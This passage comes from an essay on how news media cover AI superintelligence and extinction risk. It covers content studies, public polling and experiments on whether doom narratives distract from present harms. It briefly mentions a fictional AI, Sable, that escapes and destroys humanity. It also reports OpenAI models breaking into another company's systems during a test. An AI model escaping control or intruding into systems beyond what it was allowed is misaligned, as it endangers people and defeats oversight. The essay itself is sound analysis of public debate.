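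Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares put their conclusion in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. They argue that developers grow AI systems by training them and cannot reliably choose the systems' goals. Part of the book is a story about a fictional AI, Sable, that escapes and destroys humanity. The publisher promoted the book with praise from two well-known people who are not experts on AI, the actor Stephen Fry and the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Jacob Aron, who reviewed the book for New Scientist, found its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

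### One remark in four outlets

In July 2026, Altman said "we're now, like, in the singularity" while advising startup founders on a podcast. Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, a report on the Turkish site Teknoblog, notes that the remark came about 17 minutes into the roughly 70-minute episode, "How to Start a Startup". Küstür contrasts the gradual transformation Altman described with the sudden, uncontrolled break familiar from science fiction.

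ABC News ran the headline "OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived". Beneath it was the line that he "spoke days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own". The report's first sentence defines the singularity as a threshold at which technology can improve itself, with progress that "may prove difficult to fully control". Altman's quoted words contain no such definition. The report includes his prediction that the singularity will be "awesome for the world", but then covers the hack, a model that Anthropic had held back as too dangerous, and job losses. Its other sources are OpenAI's statement about the hack and an earlier interview with Amodei about regulation.

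Fortune's report appeared the same day and treated the remark as a claim to test. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the same optimistic prediction and compares Altman's idea of the singularity with Kurzweil's. The headline features Brian Jackson's view that the break-in did not prove Altman right, but neither report quotes Altman as saying that it did. It was Musk who declared the singularity, in response to a post that mentioned the break-in.

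Four days later, Mental Floss' *7 Books That Imagine What Happens After the Singularity* (2026) used the remark to introduce a science fiction reading list. By then the remark had already been presented as business talk, a threat and a disputed claim.

ABC News made the remark sound threatening mainly by placing it next to news of the break-in. That seems fair, because the break-in involved Altman's company and was relevant to his promise that everything would go well. The phrase "on its own" is more misleading, because a reader could easily picture a machine with its own plans instead of one working on a test that people had set.

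### Outcomes between salvation and doom

Weiss-Blatt calls the choice between AI that saves everyone and AI that kills everyone a false dichotomy. She thinks there are endless possibilities in between. Journalists report these, she says, but rarely debate them because they are less exciting. In Freethink, she asks reporters to explain what AI can actually do, avoid describing it as if it had human motives, and quote people who give evidence for moderate views. She also wants them to tell readers who is making a warning and who pays for that person's work.

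Her evidence that fear sells includes a Guardian journalist's remark that an article on the worst outcomes of AI had five times as many readers as one on the best. The comparison did not include an article on an outcome between these extremes, so it does not show how many people would read one.

People who worry about extinction can reply that an extreme outcome may deserve attention even if it is unlikely. Weiss-Blatt attributes this argument to the effective altruism movement but does not answer it directly. If the chance of extinction were one in a thousand, the expected loss among the roughly eight billion people alive would be eight million lives, more than enough to justify serious coverage. Many of those giving the warnings think the chance is far higher.

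The reply's weak point is that nobody knows how to calculate the probability, and almost any disaster looks important if it has enough victims. The same reasoning applies to utopias, since even a small chance of ending all disease would be worth a great deal. Andreessen makes a similar argument when he says that people will die if AI is slowed down. The argument therefore gives editors a reason to cover both extremes, but not to neglect everything else or to illustrate the danger with a robot from a film.

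Weiss-Blatt herself sharply divides optimists who build AI from "doomsayers" who try to stop them. Altman, Amodei and Musk fit both groups, because they build the technology and warn that it could go terribly wrong. Some of the outcomes they describe also fall between utopia and dystopia. Altman, for example, worries that a few companies might control superintelligence. People could survive that, and even get richer, while losing most of their say in how the world is run.

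## What do studies of news coverage find?

Researchers who study news coverage of AI consistently find that superintelligence gets a small share of it, and that companies and their products get much more. They disagree about whether the press has been too hopeful. They use content analysis, in which people or software sort a large number of articles by theme, source or tone and count the results. These counts are better evidence of everyday coverage than Time's covers on immortality and extinction.

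### Good news from industry

In 2017 Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz published a study of AI coverage in The New York Times from 1986 to 2016. According to Hernandes and Corsi's summary in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), articles about AI became much more common after 2009. The coverage was optimistic, especially about medicine and education, but worries about jobs, ethics and losing control of AI also grew.

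The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, examined six mainstream British outlets in 2018. Its researchers found that industry led the debate, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. Articles presented AI as a solution to problems such as cancer, and journalists rarely questioned this. In a later paper, the same researchers argued that British news led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence" because it exaggerated what AI could do and neglected its drawbacks. Coverage can create this expectation without mentioning superintelligence, for example in a story about a diagnostic tool.

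*From Industry Hype to Emerging Criticism* (Valderrama Barragán, Tironi and colleagues, 2025) reviews similar work from other countries. In Canada, a third of newspaper coverage of AI appeared in the business section. German newspapers divided their attention more evenly between economic and social effects. Another study of almost 30,000 press articles found two main kinds of criticism, one about robots in a distant future and the other about biased algorithms already in use.

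Hernandes and Corsi explain industry's lead in terms of money and time. Specialist reporters are expensive, newsrooms have been shrinking, and the remaining journalists have to produce more. They can quickly turn a company's press release into an article, and big companies can afford to issue many.

### Hawking, Musk and "expanding experts"

*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces how AI came to look like an existential threat between 2014 and 2018. Prestigious scientists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs publicly warned of extinction, the press repeated the warnings, and the warnings influenced policy documents in the EU, the UK and the US. Galanos calls the people who gave the warnings "expanding experts" because they were undeniably expert in something, but their knowledge of AI was questionable. AI experts were mostly missing from the debate, and Galanos recommended bringing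 them into policymaking.

In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos names the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk as people who popularized doomsday scenarios with little or no knowledge of AI programming. This helps explain why the warnings made news, since a famous physicist who fears machines is much more newsworthy than a less famous computer scientist who doesn't.

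It explains less well where the fear came from. Musk seems to have got the fear from Hassabis, who was building AI at the time, and Legg and Sutskever also mixed with the people who worried about superintelligence. Programming also isn't the only relevant skill, since part of the question is whether people could control something cleverer than they are. Ng knew far more about neural networks than Hawking did, but he couldn't use that knowledge to predict when superintelligence would arrive.

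Hinton fits the description even less well, because he helped to invent the technology he warns about. Neural network researchers had long avoided the name "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. In the talk, Galanos suggests that Hinton's return to the name, together with his warnings in the media, helped to make neural networks synonymous with AI and to shape European regulation.

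Only a few academic experts appeared often in the news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites a study of thirty years of American and British coverage in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70 percent of the media space. Women made up 6 percent of the experts. Reporting was also concentrated. Cade Metz, a co-author of the New York Times history of the AI laboratories, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in another sample, which covered four outlets over 11 years.

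### A year of disappointment

Coverage of AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal peaked in 2019 and then fell. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three graduate students coded 208 articles from these papers that had AI as a central subject. The articles were published between July 2021 and June 2022, a period that ended five months before ChatGPT came out.

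Benefits were the main focus of 46 percent of the articles and drawbacks of 37 percent. Few articles made grandiose promises about AI, and more described how it had fallen short of earlier promises. The New York Times, for instance, called IBM's Watson system a sobering example of hype and hubris. More than half of the articles mentioned AI's shortcomings, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of massive job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Almost no articles used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence", and those that did tended to criticize them as hype.

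Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people an article quoted had a stake in the product it discussed. Of the 52 articles that quoted only people with a stake, 71 percent were mainly positive, compared with 12 percent of the 41 that quoted no such people. This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone, because an article's subject may explain both. A reporter writing about a new product will call the company that made it, and a reporter writing about a scandal will call the critics. The articles did quote people from companies far more often than activists, in 155 articles compared with eight.

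### What ChatGPT changed

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They used software to label the situation each sentence describes and the part each phrase plays in it. In a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, the situation is a warning, the artists are the speakers, and the use of the images is the topic. This let the researchers count warnings separately from sentences where AI was simply a tool.

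The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as tenfold. The share of articles with any language of danger grew from 38 to 45 percent, and warnings became three times as common relative to everything else. Two readers checked 400 of the danger-related sentences by hand. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before the release and about two thirds of those from after it. Some of the later sentences were about fraud or cheating in exams. The share of threats with no particular harm specified roughly doubled.

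AGI appeared in 15 articles before the release and 100 after, about 1.9 percent of AI coverage both times. Someone who read the general news became much more likely to come across the idea, but only because there was more coverage of AI.

The researchers do not claim that ChatGPT caused the change in language. The second six-month period in their study also includes March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter warning about AI and calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful models. Newspapers reported the letter as a warning.

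João Magalhães and Rik Smit compared coverage of AI in The New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. They rejected the common claim that journalists had simply hyped AI. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's announcement of the study, they found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". The coverage presented AI as certain to change society, but in uncertain ways that governments, companies, experts and citizens were fighting over. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

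Magalhães thinks this still served the big technology companies, because the newspapers gave too little space to people who wanted to resist the technology altogether. O'Sullivan makes a similar complaint but blames executives for the talk of inevitability, while Magalhães blames reporters for passing it on. Magalhães accepts that the companies can push AI into people's lives in ways that are hard to avoid, so a journalist who predicted that AI would spread was probably right, but journalists can make that prediction without treating the question of whether AI should spread as closed.

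### Opinion pages in Sweden

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues studied opinion articles instead of news in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024). They searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and kept 74 articles that were really about AI. Eleven made a central argument about long-term or existential risk, 31 argued about near-term risks, and 32 made no argument about risk. Both kinds of warning became more common in 2023, but near-term warnings increased faster.

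Academics wrote 31 of the 74 articles, more than any other group. No academic computer scientist argued that AI poses a long-term risk, and neither did any politician or anyone from a campaigning organization. The academics who did argue this came mostly from mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote all four of the articles from that field.

This fits Galanos's picture of a debate led from outside computer science, but the numbers are so small that one professor who writes often can noticeably change the result. It also differs from the news pages, where industry leads, because opinion editors need people with an argument to make, and academics readily provide one.

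### Chile and Brazil

Valderrama Barragán and colleagues analyzed 6,784 articles published in four Chilean newspapers between 2008 and 2023. They used software to group words that tend to appear together into 30 topics, then read the most typical articles to identify what each topic was about. Seven business topics together account for 1,759 articles, or 26 percent. The topic closest to superintelligence is robotics, with 169 articles, or 2.5 percent. These articles often asked whether robots would surpass human intelligence, and some gave a firm answer, such as one headlined "Robots will never surpass humans."

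The Chilean articles mostly named US technology companies and said little about Chilean ones. Some journalists asked an image generator what Chilean cities would look like in 2100, or asked ChatGPT to name the country's best footballers, and then reported the answer as a story. The researchers describe this as treating AI as an oracle. The practice encourages readers to think of AI as wise, even when no one forecasts superintelligence.

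In Brazil, Hernandes and Corsi examined 3,560 articles that 13 popular outlets published between July 2023 and February 2024. The use of AI at work was the largest topic, with 31 percent of the articles. Most of these were about applying AI or finding a job that involved it, and job losses were a smaller theme. Fifteen of the twenty most common names were related to big technology companies. On the busiest day, 19 of the 53 articles were about Google launching its chatbot Bard in Brazil. Coverage of harm to society focused on deepfakes and the coming elections. The word "racism" appeared only 52 times in all the articles.

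Industry can therefore lead news coverage that includes little of what its leaders say about superintelligence. The same companies also launch phones, chips and office software every week. Even the topic covering Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023 contained only 143 articles, mostly about the sequence of events.

### Which dangers, and in whose papers

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the largest international count. It covers 42,853 English-language articles on AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o identified the 16,312 articles that reported harms and sorted the harms into categories. Economic risks appeared in about 25 percent of these articles, privacy in 13.6 percent and bias in 13 percent. Existential risks, which included loss of control and AI that works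 against human interests, appeared in 7.24 percent, or about 1,180 articles. These made up less than 3 percent of the full collection. Environmental harm appeared in 1.86 percent of the articles that reported harms.

Coverage of existential risk was most common in European and Middle Eastern outlets, at about 9 percent, and least common in African ones. It was also more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent).

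These figures are approximate. The researchers checked the model against 1,060 harms they had classified themselves, and it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They kept only the categories in which it found at least 70 percent of the cases they had marked. It could still have missed many warnings of extinction and wrongly classified other harms as such warnings.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers got a much better score, 0.90, with a simpler set of categories. This time they compared six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms appeared in 45 percent of the South African articles, 37 percent of the American ones and 25 percent of the Israeli ones. Indian outlets wrote least about discrimination and toxic content, and Australian and British outlets wrote most about deliberate misuse.

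Left-leaning and right-leaning US outlets often wrote about different problems when they covered the same danger. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 25 percent from left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets complained about chatbots that favoured the left, or about Google's Gemini drawing America's founders as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error.

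Reports about unsafe AI systems differed in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets described weak safeguards that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and the loss of control over civilization. The researchers give examples of this difference but no counts. Their two studies also use the same news database and cover the same months, so the second doesn't independently confirm that right-leaning outlets write more about extinction.

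### How much of the coverage is about superintelligence?

No two teams measured quite the same thing, but the results are close enough to compare.

| | What they counted | Superintelligence, or the nearest category | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles in three US papers, 2021–22 | Terms almost absent | Bias or inequality 25%, mass job losses 2% |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles on 18 websites, 2022–23 | AGI, 1.9% | Any language of danger, 45% after ChatGPT |
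| Bruinsma and colleagues | 74 Swedish opinion articles, 2000–2023 | Long-term or existential risk, 15% | Near-term risk 42% |
| Valderrama Barragán and colleagues | 6,784 Chilean articles, 2008–2023 | Robotics, 2.5% | Business 26% |
| Hernandes and Corsi | 3,560 Brazilian articles, 2023–24 | No topic of its own | AI at work 31% |
| Allaham and colleagues | 16,312 articles reporting harms, 27 countries, 2022–24 | Existential risks, 7.2% | Economic risks 25%, privacy 14%, bias 13% |

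I think about 2 or 3 percent of AI news in these years dealt with superintelligence or extinction. The share was higher among articles about harm and highest on the Swedish opinion pages. This makes sense because reporters cover events, and superintelligence was something people argued about but nobody had seen.

The most recent articles in the table date from October 2024. Since then, newspapers have covered AI models breaking into another company's systems, researchers resigning with warnings of extinction, and Altman and Musk declaring the singularity. The share could easily be several times higher in 2026, but these counts are too old to show whether it is.

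### Irony, paywalls and pictures

Software that scores tone usually counts positive and negative words, so a sarcastic line such as "Wonderful, another machine that will save humanity" would probably get a positive score. Counting words to identify themes can mislead in the same way. When Valderrama Barragán and colleagues counted words connected with criticism of AI, ecological issues appeared prominent, mainly because of the phrase "climate change". The researchers discovered only by reading the articles that most were about AI as a solution to climate change.

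This may partly explain why studies of tone contradict one another. Ryazanov and colleagues point out that Fast and Horvitz found much more optimism after 2010, another team found that language gradually became more negative during the same decade, and a third found no negative bias. The teams used different newspapers and methods, so it is hard to say which of them, if any, is wrong.

The research draws mainly on English-language newspapers, and The New York Times is the main source in six of the most comprehensive studies. Even the 27-country count used only articles in English, so in much of Europe and Asia it covered newspapers that most local people don't read. Exceptions include the studies of Chile, Brazil and Sweden, and *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026), which covers both English and Spanish news. It identifies "AI versus human" as one of six main narratives; others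 include business and surveillance.

Paywalls also skew which articles get studied. Ryazanov and colleagues left out subscription sites, including The New York Times and The Washington Post. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted for their 27-country study, mostly because of paywalls and missing pages. Vicsek and colleagues studied only elite newspapers. Some of the apparent change from disappointment in 2021 to alarm in 2023 could therefore come from comparing elite newspapers with free websites.

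Most of these counts also give every article equal weight, so Time's cover on the end of humanity would count the same as a paragraph about a new phone. Software that analyzes only text misses images, such as a picture of the Terminator beside a harmless story about robots. Even a perfect count of coverage would not measure its effect on what people think, because it would not show how many people saw each article, whether they read past the headline or whether they believed it.

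## What does the public believe, and do warnings of extinction distract it from present harms?

Most Americans say they are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but few bring it up unless someone asks. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University pollsters asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, 35 percent somewhat concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

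The 73 percent in the first two groups don't necessarily expect extinction. The question is about something that "could potentially" happen, and people can be concerned because it seems likely or because it would be terrible. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could honestly answer "very concerned". Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research site Our World in Data, takes the result to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk. That seems fair, but they may think the risk is very small.

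When Quinnipiac asked respondents which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own. Only 3 percent had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, who issue many of the warnings, and 45 percent had none.

It is hard to tell how much the fear of extinction has grown. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 46 percent gave one of the two most worried answers. Quinnipiac's later figure of 73 percent is hard to compare with this, because its wording is milder (a threat to survival may come to nothing) and because it telephones random numbers, while YouGov surveys volunteers online. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned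 rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent.

The polling question closest to superintelligence came from a CNN poll that same month, which covered the possibility that AI could eventually surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil has presented that possibility as good news for decades, but nearly nine in ten Americans were more concerned than excited about it, according to The Yeshiva World's *CNN Poll Finds Americans Deeply Wary Of AI, Want More Federal Oversight* (2026).

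### Middle answers and random samples

Roser compared five recent American surveys to see how much the wording mattered. In June 2026, the Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. It found that 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited, and 37 percent were equally both. In March, Quinnipiac had asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, with no middle answer. In that survey, 55 percent expected more harm and 34 percent expected more good.

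The negative share is almost the same in both surveys, but the positive share is nearly four times as large in Quinnipiac's. Many people with mildly favourable views probably choose a middle answer when one is offered. The two questions also measure different things, because someone can expect AI to do more good than harm without being excited about it. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, for example, 42 percent expected AI to affect the United States negatively over the next decade and 17 percent expected a positive effect.

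Roser left out polls of volunteers, who can differ a great deal from everyone else. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked the same question of people it had recruited at random, 3 percent agreed. YouGov also surveys volunteers, so its results are better for comparing answers than for measuring exactly how many people hold an unusual belief.

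Americans became more worried about AI in 2023, and their views have changed little since. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent. ChatGPT and a new wave of extinction warnings both spread during that period, so the trend can't show which of them caused the rise. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55 percent of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in March 2026 and 53 percent did in September, even though two OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems in between.

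*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. The poll found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Most Democrats (76 percent) and most Republicans (54 percent) thought it was too fast.

American opinion about AI is a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. In Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 percent of Americans called AI's present impact on society negative, 10 percent called it positive, and most thought it was mixed. Ipsos's 32-country survey, *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous.

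### What people bring up themselves

Asking people about extinction from AI can suggest the idea to those who may not have been thinking about it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, avoided this in the summer of 2024 by asking 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. After adjusting the results to match the population, it estimated that 9 percent of Britons would name AI. Climate change came first with 58 percent, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42 percent and pandemics with 37 percent.

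When YouGov gave Britons a list of possible causes of human extinction in 2023, 17 percent chose AI, nearly twice as many as later named it unprompted. Climate change rose from 38 percent with the list to 58 percent without it, partly because more people used all three of their choices. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible only once someone mentions it, or may think of it themselves but worry about looking silly.

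Asking about one threat at a time produces much higher figures than asking people to choose from a list. When YouGov asked about nine threats separately, 44 percent of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 25 percent said the same of an alien invasion. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where people could choose only three causes from a list, 16 percent of Americans chose AI and 2 percent chose aliens. The higher figures therefore include many people who agree that a disaster is possible but fear other things more.

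An average can hide similar differences in opinion. When Rethink Priorities had earlier asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100, the median answer was about 15 percent, but the most common was only about 1 percent. Some people must have given very high estimates, while many others practically dismissed the idea.

Even people who think AI will probably cause human extinction rarely treat it as a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In the poll, 27 percent said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters, did not name AI.

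Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. "Don't care" in the title is probably too strong. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, and voters who trust neither have little reason to choose between them based on AI. Others may have said "likely" without much thought.

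Jobs are a more immediate worry. Nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, according to a Gallup and Bentley University survey reported by Semafor. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose main worry was job losses, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the motorway day and night.

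### Tools, minds and the question of speed

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied the reasoning behind people's answers, which these percentages don't show. They looked for frames, the ready-made interpretations people use to make sense of something new. They used software to sort millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI into topics, and discussed the topics with 57 people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

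Anthis and colleagues think people rely on frames because AI is hard to think about. News arrives faster than anyone can absorb it, and people have to discuss it with colleagues, friends and relatives who may understand it differently. They also struggle to decide who is responsible for AI's effects on society and how to weigh competing goals.

The frames compete in three debates. The first, about method, is whether engineers design an AI's abilities from the top down or the abilities emerge as developers add computing power. The second, about mind, is whether AI is a passive tool or something closer to a humanlike "digital mind". The third, about morality, is how people should use AI, and especially whether they should slow its development or speed it up.

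Poll questions often fall within one of these debates. AP-NORC's question about pace belongs to the debate about morality. Quinnipiac's question, which asks respondents to choose between harmful people and harmful agents, belongs partly to the debate about mind, because someone who sees AI as a tool will naturally worry about who is using it, while someone who sees it as a mind can fear the machine itself. I infer that many answers about extinction depend more on how a person already pictures AI than on any estimate of probability. The study supports this only indirectly, since everyone interviewed worked in AI and the truck driver may reason quite differently.

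Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are difficult to promote when people fall back on familiar frames. Someone who thinks AI is both a tool that people misuse today and a possible danger in its own right may find that others hear only one of those claims.

### The distraction argument

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are among the best-known critics who think warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hanna and Bender made this argument in a 2023 essay for Scientific American, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) summarizes the critics' argument that talk of extinction concerns what future systems might do, diverts attention from harm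 that people can already demonstrate, and suits the interests of technology companies.

The argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms depends on attention being limited. If lawmakers spend a hearing on superintelligence, they can't spend it on biased software, deepfakes or lost jobs. Companies may prefer the focus on superintelligence, because rules for machines that don't exist yet cost them little today.

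Experts were already making this complaint before ChatGPT. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one researcher said that scenarios like Bostrom's were easy to talk about but not necessarily the greatest risk. The complaint became much more prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords concluded that fears of extinction were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

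*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which reports the Lords' view, objects that lists of immediate harms also neglect people in poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which began before large language models.

The distraction argument has two weaknesses. First, attention to extinction might replace attention to something unrelated rather than to present harms, or it might make people more worried about AI in general and so help campaigns against bias. Second, whether it counts as a distraction depends on how large the danger is, so people who disagree about the danger will disagree about the distraction even if they agree on where the attention went. If Hubinger is right that AI has more than a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade, lawmakers have good reason to spend a hearing on it.

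### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether extinction stories make readers less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short opening texts that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi took real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

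Participants then rated statements about AI's existential risks, its benefits, and immediate risks such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The first experiment measured "capability" by asking how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this could mix up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment used all three measures.

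If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate immediate risks lower than the control group does. The table gives the headlines' effect in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
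| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all of them were false, three or four would probably fall below 0.05 by luck, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

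The extinction headlines made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The average rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up by one point and the rest not changing. The headlines did not make people think AI was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment they made people think it was more capable of it.

Only the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate risks fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after the adjustment. The third experiment found a slight rise instead. From its published figures, I calculate a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely among Americans, but a small one is possible. The third experiment included no Britons, who made up half of the second.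 The title's claim that these stories "do not distract" is therefore slightly stronger than the study's finding of no consistent evidence that they do.

Participants generally thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to, but they rated the impact of both about equally. Taken literally, the equal ratings mean that a catastrophe for humanity would matter no more than bias or misinformation, so participants may have used the scale to express how seriously they took each statement. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that respondents were "much more worried about present risks". The ratings support this less clearly than he suggests, because someone can think misinformation is far more likely than extinction and still fear extinction more.

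The experiments are good evidence that reading a few extinction stories doesn't make individuals care less about present harms, but they didn't test the effect of years of such stories. Participants also didn't have to choose between extinction and present harms, since they could rate both dangers 9 out of 10.

The 2026 polls suggest that the public still holds both concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans thought it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. Between 45 and 54 percent would give it no part in those decisions.

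### Editors, donors and lawmakers

Editors, donors and lawmakers have limited space, money and time, so they have to choose which problems to prioritize. Warnings of extinction could crowd out other problems in those choices even if every reader cared about both.

Counts of news coverage up to 2024 show little sign that warnings of extinction distract from present harms. Extinction took up only a small share of coverage, and on Swedish opinion pages warnings about near-term risks grew faster.

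Donors also kept supporting groups that work on present harms. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after that spring's warnings of extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, though, and nobody knows how much they would have given without the warnings.

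Public attention followed a similar pattern. Google searches for critics such as Bender and Gebru, and for organizations that work on AI ethics, stayed about as common after the warnings or became more common. Several critics gained Twitter followers faster than before. A statistical model of the searches linked more interest in extinction to slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, but showed no clear effect on most other topics. The model assumes that nothing except general interest in AI affected interest in both extinction and the other topics, which is unlikely in a year with so much AI news.

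The person who compiled this evidence on grants and attention in late 2023 works in AI governance, wrote for an effective altruism audience, and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. The grants are documented, but a critic might have chosen other foundations or counted the money that went to research on extinction. The same review of the evidence also reports, in the critics' favor, that three of the four discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 concerned extinction or related dangers.

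Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticizing exaggerated claims about AI, used to accept the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's study came out in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguished between effects on individual opinion and effects on groups that lobby governments, and thought the evidence had gone against the argument in both cases. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's work, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

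## Is belief in the singularity a form of religion?

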